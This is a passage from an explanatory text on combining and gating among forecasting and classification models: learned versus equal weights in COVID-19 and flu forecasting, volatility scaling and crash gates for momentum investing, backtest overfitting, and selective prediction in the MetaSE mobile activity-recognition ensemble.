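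The gate then took a weighted mean or a weighted median at each quantile. The weighted median is the lowest forecast for which the models forecasting that number or less hold at least half the weight. Medians limit the effect of wild forecasts, which teams sometimes submitted after a software error or a glitch in the data. If four teams forecast 90, 100, 110 and 10,000 deaths, the mean is 2,575 and the ordinary median is 105. But if one model holds more than half the weight, the weighted median is that model's forecast, even if it is wild.

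The choice of baseline affects how good a gate looks. A gate that beats the equal-weight mean may only have removed a few absurd forecasts, which an equal-weight median does without any training. Ray and colleagues used that median as their reference because it was the Hub's official method for most of the period. They also trained the gate only on the data available on each date, since states often revised their counts later and a gate trained on the revised figures would have used information that forecasters didn't have at the time.

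The researchers developed their methods on forecasts up to April 2021, finalized them on 3 May 2021 and then tracked their performance until March 2022. The table shows which approach had the better average score.

| Forecasts | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| United States, development period | Learned weights | Learned weights |
| United States, later test | Learned weights | Equal-weight median |
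| Europe, later test | Equal-weight median | Equal-weight median |

The top row is the weakest evidence, because Ray and colleagues chose their settings using those forecasts. On US deaths, the median with learned weights kept its advantage in the later test and beat the equal-weight median in nearly every week. The Hub adopted it for its official death forecasts in November 2021. On US cases, the weighted median's average WIS, measured in weekly cases per state, was about 2,400 worse than the equal-weight median's, a gap too large to fit on their chart.

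The European failure arose at least partly because roughly half the models covered only a few countries. The gate chose ten models for the whole continent, so in many countries only a few of the ten had forecasts. Ray and colleagues suspect that including every model, or learning weights separately for groups of countries, would have helped, but they didn't test either idea.

### Trust that arrives too late

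The same gate succeeded on deaths but failed on cases because turns in deaths are easier to predict. Deaths follow cases by some weeks, so a good model can use case counts to anticipate those turns. UMass-MechBayes and Karlen-pypm forecast deaths well for long stretches, and the gate identified and kept them. Cases have no early signal of comparable value. The models with the best recent record on cases had often just extended the current trend, which works until the trend turns.

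For many months the gate relied on a model called LNQ-ens1 for cases and did well. When that team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, the gate moved its weight to Karlen-pypm. In July Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score in the Hub by a wide margin. But it kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. The gate had raised the model's weight just as its forecasts went wrong. Much the same happened in January 2022 with JHUAPL-Bucky, which was one of the few models to predict the rise of the Omicron wave but then overshot near the peak.

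Some of this delay is unavoidable, because nobody can score a four-week-ahead forecast until four weeks have passed, and by then a wave may be close to its peak. Setting the weights from a shorter period of past forecasts would not obviously help either. Ray and colleagues calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight and found that they were only weakly related to the next week's.

They also looked at forecasts made one week before local peaks, counting 159 such peaks in cases across the states and territories. For cases, the gate was more accurate than the equal-weight median in the peak week but had much larger errors in the weeks after it. For deaths, the two did about equally well near the peaks.

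In January 2022 Ray and colleagues tried limiting how much weight one model could have. For cases, a cap of 20% or 30% made the average score much better, and nearly all the gain came from short periods around the peaks. For deaths, a cap of 30% or more made little difference because the gate rarely gave one model that much weight. The Hub then adopted a 30% cap. Ray and colleagues warn that they chose it after seeing the scores, which carries a mild version of the overfitting risk in trading backtests.

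The plain median's stability also has a drawback. At the start of each wave of cases, at most two models correctly predicted the growth, and one or two outlying forecasts barely move a median of all the models. An automatic outlier filter could make this worse, since a correct forecast of exponential growth looks much like a mistaken one until the case counts are known.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

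Economists had encountered this problem decades earlier. In 2004 James Stock and Mark Watson named it the *forecast combination puzzle*, the repeated finding that simple averages match or beat combinations with carefully estimated weights. It seems puzzling because any weighting method could assign equal weights, so a good method should never do worse than a simple average.

The catch is that the method has to estimate the weights from limited data. Suppose two teams make unbiased forecasts, their errors are unrelated and each has an error variance (average squared error) of σ². If the first team gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the error variance of the combination is

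w²σ² + (1 − w)²σ² = σ² [ ½ + 2(w − ½)² ].

The variance of the combined forecast is lowest at w = ½. With σ² = 100, equal weights give a variance of 50. If a run of luck makes the first team look better and the gate gives it a weight of 0.7, the variance rises to 58. A weight of 0.3 also gives 58, so mistakes in opposite directions don't cancel out over time. Any error in the weight raises the variance, and a gate that learns the weight from data will almost never estimate exactly ½.

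When the teams differ in skill, the ideal weight for the first team is w* = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²), and a gate that uses w instead adds

(σ₁² + σ₂²) × (w − w*)²

to the variance. Equal weights miss the ideal as well, by the distance between ½ and w*. The learned weight therefore wins only if its typical error is smaller than that distance. The next table applies this to three pairs of teams. Its last column is a rough calculation of the typical error after twelve rounds, for normally distributed errors that are independent from one round to the next.

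| Error variances | Ideal weight for the better team | Error the gate can afford | Typical error after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 80 and 100 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 25 and 100 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

In the middle row, one team really is better, but the gate would need about 80 rounds before its estimate was worth using. In the bottom row, twelve rounds are plenty. The Hub scored dozens of states each week, so it had more than twelve errors per model. But Cramer and colleagues note that errors are correlated across places and weeks, so the extra scores add less information than the same number of independent scores would.

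Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis gave a similar explanation in 2009. As *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises it, a simple average can beat estimated weights when the ideal weights are nearly equal. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that estimated weights can end up further from the ideal than equal weights, and that sudden changes in the underlying process make the estimates even less stable. *Forecast combinations* (2022) reviews another explanation, which is that estimated weights are random, so using them to combine unbiased forecasts can produce a biased result.

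*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) attributes the puzzle partly to the statistical tests used to compare combinations. When two combinations use the same models with different weights, random variation in the models' forecasts can hide even a large difference due to the weights. A gate that fails to beat equal weights in a test may therefore still be slightly better. This is little help to an operator choosing between them, because an advantage too small to detect may not justify the extra complexity and the risk of a bad month.

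Learned weights are worth using when differences in skill are large, last long enough to be useful and can be measured well. US death forecasts came fairly close to meeting these conditions. In the French electricity test, which had thousands of half-hours and a fixed set of models, the best rule with learned weights beat equal weights by 14%. US case forecasts fell short mainly because differences in skill didn't last. Karlen-pypm's lead in July 2021 was large and the Hub measured it correctly, but the lead was gone before the gate could use it.

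### Influenza since the pandemic

The CDC runs a similar exercise for influenza, called FluSight, in which teams forecast weekly hospital admissions. Its ensemble has a less impressive record against its members. It was the second most accurate model in 2021–22 and the fifth in 2022–23, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*.

The best model in 2023–24 was Flusion. *Flusion* (2024) attributes its success mainly to one component, a gradient-boosting model trained jointly on several kinds of surveillance data from many places. This is some support for the generalist, since pooling the data before training helped more than any choice among separate forecasts. In 2024–25, PSI-PROF led with a mean WIS of 128.6, compared with 140.8 for the ensemble, according to the *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon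 University.

The 9% gap is a weaker case for learned weights than it may look, because a gate would have had to identify PSI-PROF before or during the season, and the previous season's winner was a different model. Delphi's own entry combined several models with weights that could differ from state to state, and its makers changed it several times. It scored 139.7, less than 1% better than the ensemble. The two combined different sets of models, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest that hand-adjusted weights captured much of the available gain.

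A more favourable result for learned weights comes from *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025), which applied a new weighting method to the 2023–24 FluSight forecasts and reports that it was effective. The method started with equal weights and updated them weekly over a 29-week season. The weights stayed close to equal early in the season, so the method's success is weak evidence against equal weighting in those weeks. Later, several models lost most of their weight and a few gained, though the estimates of the larger weights were also less certain.

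A model's score on its own may also be the wrong basis for its weight, since a poor model can still improve a combination, as the Saturday model did in France. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) studied how individual models affect an ensemble of influenza and COVID-19 forecasts in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*. They note that this effect is hard to measure, particularly across several diseases and region sizes.

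Ray and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to let the weights depend on current conditions, such as whether cases are rising or falling. A gate could then use Karlen-pypm at the start of a wave and drop it near the peak, without waiting for its scores to collapse. Learning such a rule takes data from several waves, which influenza provides because it returns every winter. But the models change between winters. Influpaint, for example, ranked ninth of 17 in 2022–23 and was among the top models in 2024–25, after its developers had reworked the algorithm and the training data, as *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* describes. A gate trained on the 2022–23 season would have learned from an outdated version of the model.

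## Deciding when to switch off a trading strategy

A gate for flu forecasts can be tested every winter, when flu returns. An investor deciding when to switch off a trading strategy may wait decades between tests, because the conditions that ruin a strategy can be very rare.

The best-studied example is momentum investing. The investor buys the shares that have recently risen the most (winners) and *sells short* those that have fallen the most (losers). Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later at the new price. The strategy makes money as long as the winners keep doing better than the losers. Most investors who use momentum hold it alongside other strategies. The gate sets how much money goes into momentum, and the fallback is to put the rest into the other strategies or safe government bills.

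### Steady profits and rare crashes

Daniel and Moskowitz (2015), in *Momentum Crashes*, tracked this strategy in US shares from 1927 to March 2013. Every month they ranked all shares by return over the previous year, leaving out the latest month because very recent price moves tend to reverse. The strategy was to buy the top tenth and sell short the same dollar amount of the bottom tenth.

Momentum earned an average of 17.9% a year with a *volatility* (the standard deviation of its returns) of 30%. Investors usually compare strategies by the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility. The ratio was 0.60 for momentum and 0.41 for the stock market.

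The average includes some enormous losses. In July and August 1932, as the market rebounded from the bottom of the Great Depression, the winners rose 32% and the losers rose 232%. The strategy lost 61% in the first month and 74% in the second. From March to May 2009, the winners rose 8% and the losers rose 163%.

These crashes all happen because, after a long fall in the market, the losers are mostly shares that move sharply with the market, often in companies with heavy debts. In March 2009 they included Citigroup, Ford and General Motors, and these shares had fallen an average of 84% from their peaks. If the market recovers and such companies survive, their shares can multiply in value. Daniel and Moskowitz estimate that in a bear market the strategy gains about 0.7% for each 1% the market falls, but loses about 1.5% for each 1% it rises.

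A month counts here as a bear-market month if the market's return over the previous two years was negative. Only 183 of the 1,035 months qualify, but they include 14 of the strategy's 15 worst months. The exception was January 2001, when the strategy lost 49%. The market rose in all 15 of the worst months.

The simplest gate would switch momentum off in every bear-market month. According to the regressions in Daniel and Moskowitz, the strategy lost an average of 0.7% a month in those months and earned 2.0% a month in the others, so this gate would have helped. But the bear-market loss comes from 14 crash months. In the other 169, a calculation from the same figures gives an average gain of about 2.5% a month. Dropping the worst months raises any average, but here removing only July and August 1932 is enough to bring the bear-market average just above zero. The gate's estimated benefit therefore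 depends heavily on two months out of 87 years, although an investor would still have had good reason to avoid a very volatile strategy that earned almost nothing.

### Scaling exposure

Daniel and Moskowitz's own gate adjusts the size of the position. It sets the weight on momentum in proportion to

μ / σ²,

where μ is the strategy's forecast return for the coming month and σ² is its forecast variance, the square of the volatility. Doubling the forecast return doubles the position, and doubling the volatility cuts it to a quarter. In the version that an investor could have used at the time, σ² comes from the strategy's daily returns over the previous 126 trading days, about six months. The forecast μ is lower in bear markets, and the more volatile the market has been, the lower it gets.

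Two simpler rules leave out the return forecast. One, which Barroso and Santa-Clara had proposed, divides the position by the volatility, so that risk stays roughly constant. The other divides it by the variance.

Suppose that in calm times momentum has a volatility of 20% a year and a forecast return of 18%, and every rule holds one full position. In a panic, the volatility rises to 60% and the forecast return drops to 6%. A rule that divides by volatility cuts its position to a third. One that divides by variance cuts it to a ninth, and one that also scales with the forecast return cuts it to 1/27. The table shows what each rule would gain or lose in the following month.

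| Rule | Position in the panic | If momentum loses 45% | If momentum gains 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1 | −45% | +20% |
| Divide by volatility | 0.33 | −15% | +6.7% |
| Divide by variance | 0.11 | −5% | +2.2% |
| Forecast return divided by variance | 0.04 | −1.7% | +0.7% |

The last column is the price of a false alarm, and since most bear-market months are not crashes, the investor pays it often.

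The next table gives the Sharpe ratios that Daniel and Moskowitz found for January 1934 to March 2013, before trading costs.

| Rule | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Static | 0.68 |
| Divide by volatility | 1.04 |
| Divide by variance | 1.13 |
| Forecast return divided by variance, past data only | 1.19 |
| Forecast return divided by variance, estimated on the full period | 1.20 |

About 70% of the improvement over the static strategy comes from dividing by volatility. The return forecast, the only part that uses the bear-market signal, raises the ratio from 1.13 to 1.19. One likely reason is that six months of daily returns are enough to estimate volatility, but an investor can learn how momentum behaves in a panic only from earlier panics.

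The test in the second-to-last row is made fairer by taking the coefficients for each month only from earlier months, but it starts in 1934, after the worst crash. It therefore shows how an investor who had already seen the 1932 crash would have done, not one who was invested during it. Daniel and Moskowitz also chose the form of the rule, including the two-year definition of a bear market, after seeing all the crashes.

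Data mining is a real danger with so few crashes, but the rule beat both the static strategy and the constant-volatility one in every test: four separate periods of American history, several countries' stock markets, and bonds, currencies, commodities and stock-index futures. This makes a pure fluke unlikely, although the tests are not fully independent, because a crisis like that of 2008–09 hits many markets at once.

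### Gains that depend on hindsight

An earlier remedy for momentum crashes shows how much better a gate can look when it is tested with information from the future. Grundy and Martin had proposed cancelling the strategy's market exposure with an opposite bet, but they estimated that exposure partly from returns in the following months. Daniel and Moskowitz found that the hedged strategy avoided the 1932 crash when they used future returns, but with only past returns it did worse than the unhedged strategy up to 1939 and no better over the full period. The exposure changes as the market rebounds, and past data show the change only after the losses have occurred.

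In 2017 Moreira and Muir reported that scaling by variance improved a wide range of strategies, not only momentum. Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues (2020), in *On the performance of volatility-managed portfolios*, tested this on 103 stock strategies. They divided each month's position by the variance of the strategy's daily returns in the previous month. The Sharpe ratio rose for 53 strategies and fell for 50, close to the even split expected by chance.

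Scaling by variance works if volatility persists from month to month and the extra risk brings no extra return. Cederburg and colleagues simulated returns under both conditions, and scaling improved an average of 66 of the 103 strategies. In the real data it improved 53, significantly fewer, which suggests that many strategies do earn higher returns in volatile months. An investor who cuts back in those months reduces risk but also gives up some return.

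Moreira and Muir had reached a more favourable conclusion because they used an easier test, which was whether an investor could gain by mixing the scaled and original versions of a strategy. A mixture can help even if the scaled version is worse, because the two versions don't always rise and fall together. Suppose the two have the same volatility and a correlation of 0.6, and the original earns 10% a year. The best mixture then includes some of the scaled version as long as the scaled version earns more than 0.6 × 10 = 6%. By this test, 77 of the 103 strategies benefited.

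To get that benefit, however, the investor needs the right mixture, which depends on average returns over the whole period. For the stock market, the best mixture was 72% scaled and 28% original, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the original alone. Among the nine best-known strategies, the best share for the scaled version ranged from −60% to 98%, so no single mixture would have worked for all of them.

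Cederburg and colleagues therefore had an imaginary investor estimate the mixture from ten years of data and update it each month as more arrived. For the stock market, the real-time mixture had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, compared with 0.46 for the unscaled market over the same months. The scaled version had done very well around the Great Depression, so the investor learned to favour it, but after the first ten years it did worse than the unscaled market. The same thing happened with the COVID-19 gate, which put its weight on Karlen-pypm just as that model's forecasts went wrong, but the investor's mistake lasted for decades.

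The real-time mixture had the lower Sharpe ratio for 58 of the 103 strategies. It also had the lower *certainty-equivalent return*, the guaranteed return that a cautious investor would accept in place of the risky one, for 72. Cederburg and colleagues reached the same conclusion with longer training periods, a moving window, and tighter limits on borrowing. They attribute the shortfall mainly to changes over time in the relation between the scaled and original versions.

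Momentum was the main exception. In the direct comparison, scaling improved all nine momentum-type strategies in the sample, five of them significantly. For the standard momentum strategy, the real-time mixture reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.92, against 0.49 without scaling. The results of Cederburg and colleagues therefore support the gate that Daniel and Moskowitz built, but not the idea that it works for strategies in general. Applying the same rule to another strategy picked at random would more likely have hurt performance than helped it.

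### The dispute over factor timing

Momentum is one of many *factors*, characteristics that investors use to choose shares. Another is value, or how cheap a share is relative to measures such as the company's assets. *Factor timing* is the attempt to hold more of each factor when it is about to do well. Research Affiliates and AQR Capital Management, two investment firms that sell factor products, have argued over whether this is possible.

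Writing for Research Affiliates, Arnott, Beck and Kalesnik (2016) argue in *Timing “Smart Beta” Strategies?* that a factor's good record often comes from rising prices, which leave the factor expensive and likely to disappoint. They therefore recommend leaning moderately towards factors that are cheap compared with their own history. Part of their evidence compares three imaginary investors using eight US factors between 1977 and 2016. Each year, one bought the three factors with the best past returns, another bought the three with the worst, and the third held all eight equally.

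| Investor | Return a year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Three best past performers | 1.2% | 0.14 |
| Three worst past performers | 3.3% | 0.39 |
| All eight equally | 2.4% | 0.52 |

The first investor uses the same kind of evidence as the gates for French electricity, which moved weight towards models with good recent records. This approach did badly with factors. A factor can become expensive because people have bought it, whereas trusting an electricity model doesn't make it less accurate.

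The difference between the first two investors has a t-statistic of only 0.91, and researchers usually want about 2 before they rule out chance. Equal weighting also had the best Sharpe ratio, a result similar to the forecast combination puzzle. Arnott and colleagues say that they would accept a slightly lower ratio for a materially higher return, since investors can't spend a Sharpe ratio. But an investor who can borrow can use a higher Sharpe ratio to earn a higher return at the same volatility. Scaled up to the contrarian investor's volatility of about 8.5%, the equal-weight portfolio would have earned about 4.4% a year before borrowing costs, compared with the contrarian's 3.3%.

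Clifford Asness of AQR warned against factor timing in *The Siren Song of Factor Timing* (2016), calling the historical record of timing based on factors' own valuations very weak. Asness, Chandra and colleagues then tested this approach on value, momentum and low-risk shares in *Contrarian Factor Timing is Deceptively Difficult* (2017). They let the weight on each factor move between 50% and 150% of its normal level, depending on how cheap the factor was (Saklatvala, 2018, *Practical Applications of Contrarian Factor Timing Is Deceptively Difficult*). This brought no compelling improvement in return or Sharpe ratio for a portfolio of several factors including value.

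Saklatvala reports two explanations from the AQR team. The first is that buying whatever factor is cheap is itself a form of value investing. If the portfolio already contains the value factor, the gate mostly adds more of that specialist. The second is that a factor portfolio can hold quite different shares three months from now, so the cheapness of today's shares may do little to predict its later returns. This applies especially to momentum, which reranks its shares every month.

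The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In an interview with Financial Advisor, Arnott agreed that aggressive timing is dangerous and said that chasing past performance is worse. Asness conceded in AQR's *Factor Timing is Hard* that an earlier paper of his had been too optimistic about timing. He had written it with data from the technology bubble around 2000, a single episode in which timing worked.

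The evidence favours AQR's position for an investor who already holds several factors, which is the case that matters for a gate. A longer study, also from AQR's side of the debate, supports the same conclusion. In *How Do Factor Premia Vary Over Time?*, Ilmanen, Israel and Moskowitz examined four factors in six kinds of asset over a century and found modest predictability that probably would not cover the costs of trading on it. Moskowitz also co-wrote *Momentum Crashes*, and his disclosed relationship with AQR gives him an interest in momentum investing.

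### Few crashes and many rules

The French electricity gates made thousands of forecasts in a year, each of which was a small test. A gate for momentum crashes gets far fewer tests, even with many months of data. The 15 worst months fall into roughly five episodes, in the early 1930s, the late 1930s, 1974, 2001–02 and 2009. Only one of the 15 falls between 1940 and 1999, so a researcher with data from only those sixty years would have had almost nothing to learn from.

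Suppose a worthless rule has an even chance of keeping the investor out of any given crash. It avoids all five crashes since 1927 with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. Someone who tries 100 such rules can expect to find about three that avoided every crash.

The best of many trading rules can look good by luck even if none of them works. If N independent rules all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, their measured ratios over T years of data will still differ from zero by chance, with a standard error of about 1/√T, or 0.32 over ten years. The chance that all N rules score below z standard errors is Φ(z)ᴺ, where Φ(z) is the chance that any one of them does. Setting this equal to one half gives the median score of the best rule. With 100 rules, Φ(z) has to be 0.993, so z is about 2.46, and the best rule's median Sharpe ratio over ten years is 2.46 × 0.32, or about 0.78.

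| Worthless rules tried | Typical best Sharpe ratio, 10 years | Typical best Sharpe ratio, 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.51 |

The best of 100 worthless rules over ten years looks better than the static momentum strategy did over eight decades. A *backtest* applies a rule to past data, and choosing the rule with the best backtest partly means choosing the luckiest one. This problem is called *backtest overfitting*. The chosen rule is still worthless, so its expected Sharpe ratio over the next ten years is zero.

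Real trading rules overlap, so 100 variants of one idea count as fewer than 100 independent tries. But nobody knows how many rules other people tried and never published. Arnott and colleagues cite a count of 314 published factors by the end of 2012. They write in an earlier article, *To Win with “Smart Beta” Ask If the Price Is Right*, that few products, if any, reach the market without an excellent historical return, so the past returns investors see are a selected sample.

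The usual protection is to set aside some data, choose the rule without it, and test the rule on it once. This often fails for crashes. If five crash episodes occur at random over 87 years, a given ten-year period has a 56% chance of containing none. In a test period without a crash, a gate that never responds would pass, and a gate that correctly reduces risk in dangerous conditions might look like a waste of money.

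The bear-market signal holds up fairly well against these objections. It was on in only 18% of months, but during at least part of all five episodes. A random signal that was on equally often would do this perhaps once in several thousand tries, so luck is a plausible explanation only if researchers tried a very large number of signals. The behaviour of indebted companies in a rebound is also a reason to expect the pattern. The data give much stronger support to the claim that momentum is riskier after a long market fall than to any particular figure for what an investor gains by acting on it.

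### The price of each switch

Unlike a weather service changing the weights on its forecasts, an investor who switches a strategy off and on has to pay trading costs. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 0.5% of the value traded. Closing a $1 momentum position means selling $1 of winners and buying back $1 of losers, and reopening it means reversing those trades. The $4 of trading would cost 2 cents. Since the strategy lost an average of 0.7% a month in bear markets, the investor would have to stay out for about three months to recover that cost. The extra cost of switching is somewhat lower than this because an investor who never switches off also trades every month as the rankings change, but it may be higher in a panic, when shares close to bankruptcy are expensive to trade.

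Scaling avoids sudden exits but requires constant adjustment. In *Momentum Crashes*, the position under the full rule ranged from 5.4 times the normal size in November 1952 to −0.6 times in March 1938, when the rule bet against momentum. It varied 3.6 times as much as the position under the constant-volatility rule. Daniel and Moskowitz say that the full rule would certainly cost more to trade, but their Sharpe ratios exclude that cost. Even the simpler variance rule that Cederburg and colleagues tested required a momentum position more than 8.6 times the normal size in 1% of months, which few investors could borrow enough to hold.

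DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal (2022), in *A Multifactor Perspective on Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, cite Barroso and Detzel's finding that the gains from scaling single factors do not survive trading costs. They propose setting the weights on several factors together, with each weight depending on the volatility of the whole market. They report that this portfolio beat the same kind of portfolio with fixed weights, after costs and on data not used to fit it. One possible reason is that trades for different factors partly cancel out. If momentum calls for selling a share that value calls for buying, an investor who uses both can avoid the trade and its cost.

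## Judging a sensing model by its own output

When a phone classifies its owner's movements as walking, sitting or climbing stairs, nobody supplies the right answer later, whereas an investor eventually finds out what a strategy earned. A gate on the phone therefore can't learn from past losses. It has to judge each model by the model's own output, such as its confidence or how its answer compares with those of other models. The phone has to run a model to get that output, and every run uses battery.

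*Metacognitive Selective Ensemble for Mobile Systems* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaSE, a system built for this situation. It keeps ten models on the device, runs three of them on each *window* (a short stretch of sensor readings), and replaces any that appear to be wrong. The design builds on the older question of when to throw a prediction away.

### When to reject a prediction

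C. K. Chow studied this question in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. Suppose a misread character costs 1, a correct reading costs nothing, and passing the character to a clerk costs c. If the machine is right with probability p, accepting its reading costs 1 − p on average. *Chow's rule* is to accept the reading only if

p ≥ 1 − c.

If the clerk costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should give the clerk every character it has less than an 80% chance of reading correctly. This threshold comes from the baker's break-even formula with L_in = 0, L_out = 1 and L_gen = c. The baker applied the formula to the gate's average accuracy, whereas Chow's rule applies it to each prediction.

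In practice nobody knows p, so the operator usually substitutes the model's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any answer, and chooses a cut-off. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines the two quantities that the cut-off trades against each other. *Coverage* is the share of inputs the system answers, and *selective risk* is the average loss on those inputs. The *risk-coverage curve* plots risk against coverage.

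The table lists ten invented predictions from most to least confident. The risk in each row is the error rate if the system keeps that prediction and all those above it. The last column shows the risk if an oracle had ranked all the correct predictions first.

| Coverage | Confidence | Answer | Risk | Risk with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | Right | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0.97 | Right | 0% | 0% |
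| 30% | 0.95 | Right | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0.93 | Wrong | 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.90 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 60% | 0.85 | Right | 17% | 0% |
| 70% | 0.80 | Right | 14% | 0% |
| 80% | 0.70 | Wrong | 25% | 13% |
| 90% | 0.60 | Right | 22% | 22% |
| 100% | 0.55 | Wrong | 30% | 30% |

With a cut-off of 0.80, the system answers seven times and makes one mistake, so rejecting three predictions halves the error rate. A stricter cut-off of 0.93 would raise the error rate to 25%, because the system would still accept the confident mistake in the fourth row.

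Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. Here that area, the average of the ten risks, is 0.153, compared with 0.065 for perfect ordering and an expected 0.30 for random ordering. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out, a model that makes many errors has a large area even if its confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. For example, a model with five errors in ten, all ranked last, would have an area of 0.177, which is worse than 0.153 even though its ordering is perfect.

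*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) therefore measures how far a system falls short of its own oracle. By this measure, the shortfall is 0.088 for the model in the table and zero for the model with five errors. Part of any shortfall may be impossible to remove. If sitting and standing produce the same sensor readings, for example, no confidence score can distinguish a correct guess from a wrong one.

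### Calibration and ordering

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful to a gate. Suppose a model gives ten answers, all with 70% confidence, and gets seven right. It is calibrated, but no cut-off can separate its three errors from its right answers. Now suppose another model has 99% confidence in its seven right answers and 98% in its three wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, but a cut-off of 98.5% removes every error.

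The common remedy for overconfidence is to rescale a model's confidence after training. Rabanser and Papernot show that if the rescaling preserves the order of the predictions, the shortfall stays the same, because the system keeps the same predictions at any coverage. The most widely used method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which can change the order slightly. In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, temperature scaling made the networks much better calibrated but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because averaging changes the order more.

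Calibration still matters when a gate compares different models. If 90% confidence means 90% accuracy for one specialist and 60% for another, a gate that follows the more confident one will choose the second too often. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes a related problem in evaluation. It pools the predictions of five classifiers, each with its own temperature, and warns that the area under the pooled curve can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate areas.

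### How MetaSE chooses its models

MetaSE's ten models have the same architecture and training data, and differ only in their random starting values and the order of the data during training. None was designed to be a specialist, but they make different mistakes. On HHAR, a set of phone recordings of six activities, the average Transformer model classified 75.5% of windows correctly, but for 95.3% of windows at least one of the ten was right.

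On each window, MetaSE goes through four steps.

1. The three awake models classify the window.
2. A small network attached to each model, its *rejecter*, estimates whether the answer is right.
3. MetaSE combines the accepted answers, giving more weight to models with a large *margin*, the gap between their highest and second-highest probabilities.
4. A *routing table* selects a sleeping model to replace each rejected one from the next window onwards.

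The first window is the only one on which all ten models run, and the three with the highest acceptance scores start awake. If the rejecters later reject all three at once, MetaSE still uses their combined answer and keeps them awake.

A rejecter uses more than the model's confidence. It receives the model's full set of probabilities, its margin, and a ratio based on *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how widely the data normally spread in each direction. The ratio compares the distance from the model's internal representation of the window to the typical one for the chosen activity with the distance to the nearest alternative. The rejecter also receives the share of the other awake models that agree, the largest margin among those that disagree, and the number of times the model has changed its answer over five windows.

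Lee and colleagues train a separate rejecter for each model, using labelled examples, to tell that model's right answers from its wrong ones. They save versions of the rejecter during a second stage of training and choose the one that makes groups of three models most accurate, because removing a wrong answer matters only if it improves the group's answer.

The routing table has to work without any output from the sleeping models. For every model k, answer c and candidate j, it stores

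τ(k, c, j) = the probability that j is right when k has wrongly answered c.

Suppose model 4 wrongly answers "walking upstairs". If model 7 is right in 60% of such cases and model 2 in 35%, model 7 takes over. For a wrong "sitting", the order might be reversed. With ten models and six activities, the table has only 600 numbers. A router for language models also tends to choose before the candidates have answered, but it can use the question, while this table uses nothing from the current window except the wrong answer.

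Replacing a model one window late can still help because errors persist. In HHAR, a model that was wrong on one window was much more likely than usual to be wrong on the next if the person continued the same activity. The link was much weaker when the activity changed. In one recorded stream, MetaSE kept the same three models for a median of three windows and an average of about nine.

The rejecters and the routing table both learn from the training data, which may be a weakness. If the ten models learned from the same examples, they will make few errors on them, and those errors may differ from the ones they make on a new person. It would be safer to train both on data from people whom none of the models had seen.

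### Accuracy and cost

Lee and colleagues tested MetaSE on four public datasets of six activities each, always on people who were not in the training data. They built pools from four architectures, which gives 16 combinations of dataset and architecture. The table shows their accuracy figures averaged over the architectures.

| Method | Models run per window | HHAR | UCI-HAR | WISDM | MotionSense | All |
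|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 1 | 83.7% | 88.0% | 84.7% | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| Best single model, chosen in hindsight | 1 | 86.9% | 89.4% | 87.4% | 89.1% | 88.2% |
| Fixed group of three | 3 | 89.0% | 88.5% | 86.1% | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| All ten, equal weights | 10 | 90.4% | 89.9% | 86.9% | 88.6% | 88.9% |
| MetaSE | 3 | 90.4% | 89.8% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| Oracle: at least one of ten is right | 10 | 95.3% | 94.1% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |

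MetaSE beat the fixed group in 14 of the 16 combinations and the equal-weight baseline in 11. Its average lead over the baseline is only 0.4 points, and the published table has no margins of error. HHAR contains data from nine people, and only two or three of them can have been in the test. The results support the claim that MetaSE matches the full pool with about a third of the computation, but are weak evidence that it is more accurate.

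The lead over the fixed group is larger, averaging 1.6 points, but the comparison is easy because the fixed group is the three models that MetaSE picked on the first window. Three models chosen for their accuracy on a separate set of people would have been a harder test.

Lee and colleagues also compared MetaSE with *dynamic ensemble selection*, an older approach that relies on the models that did well on similar past inputs. One such method, KNORA-U, finds the labelled examples closest to the new input and gives each model one vote for every example it classified correctly. If three models classified six, four and none of seven examples correctly, they get six, four and no votes. Another method, META-DES, trains a separate classifier to predict whether each model is competent for the input.

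In 15 of the 16 combinations, MetaSE beat a version of KNORA-U that chooses three models before running any of them. On every dataset, MetaSE also beat versions of KNORA-U and META-DES that ran all ten models, when results were averaged over the architectures. A likely reason is that KNORA-U relies on how a model handled similar movements by other people, while a rejecter relies on how the model is handling the current person.

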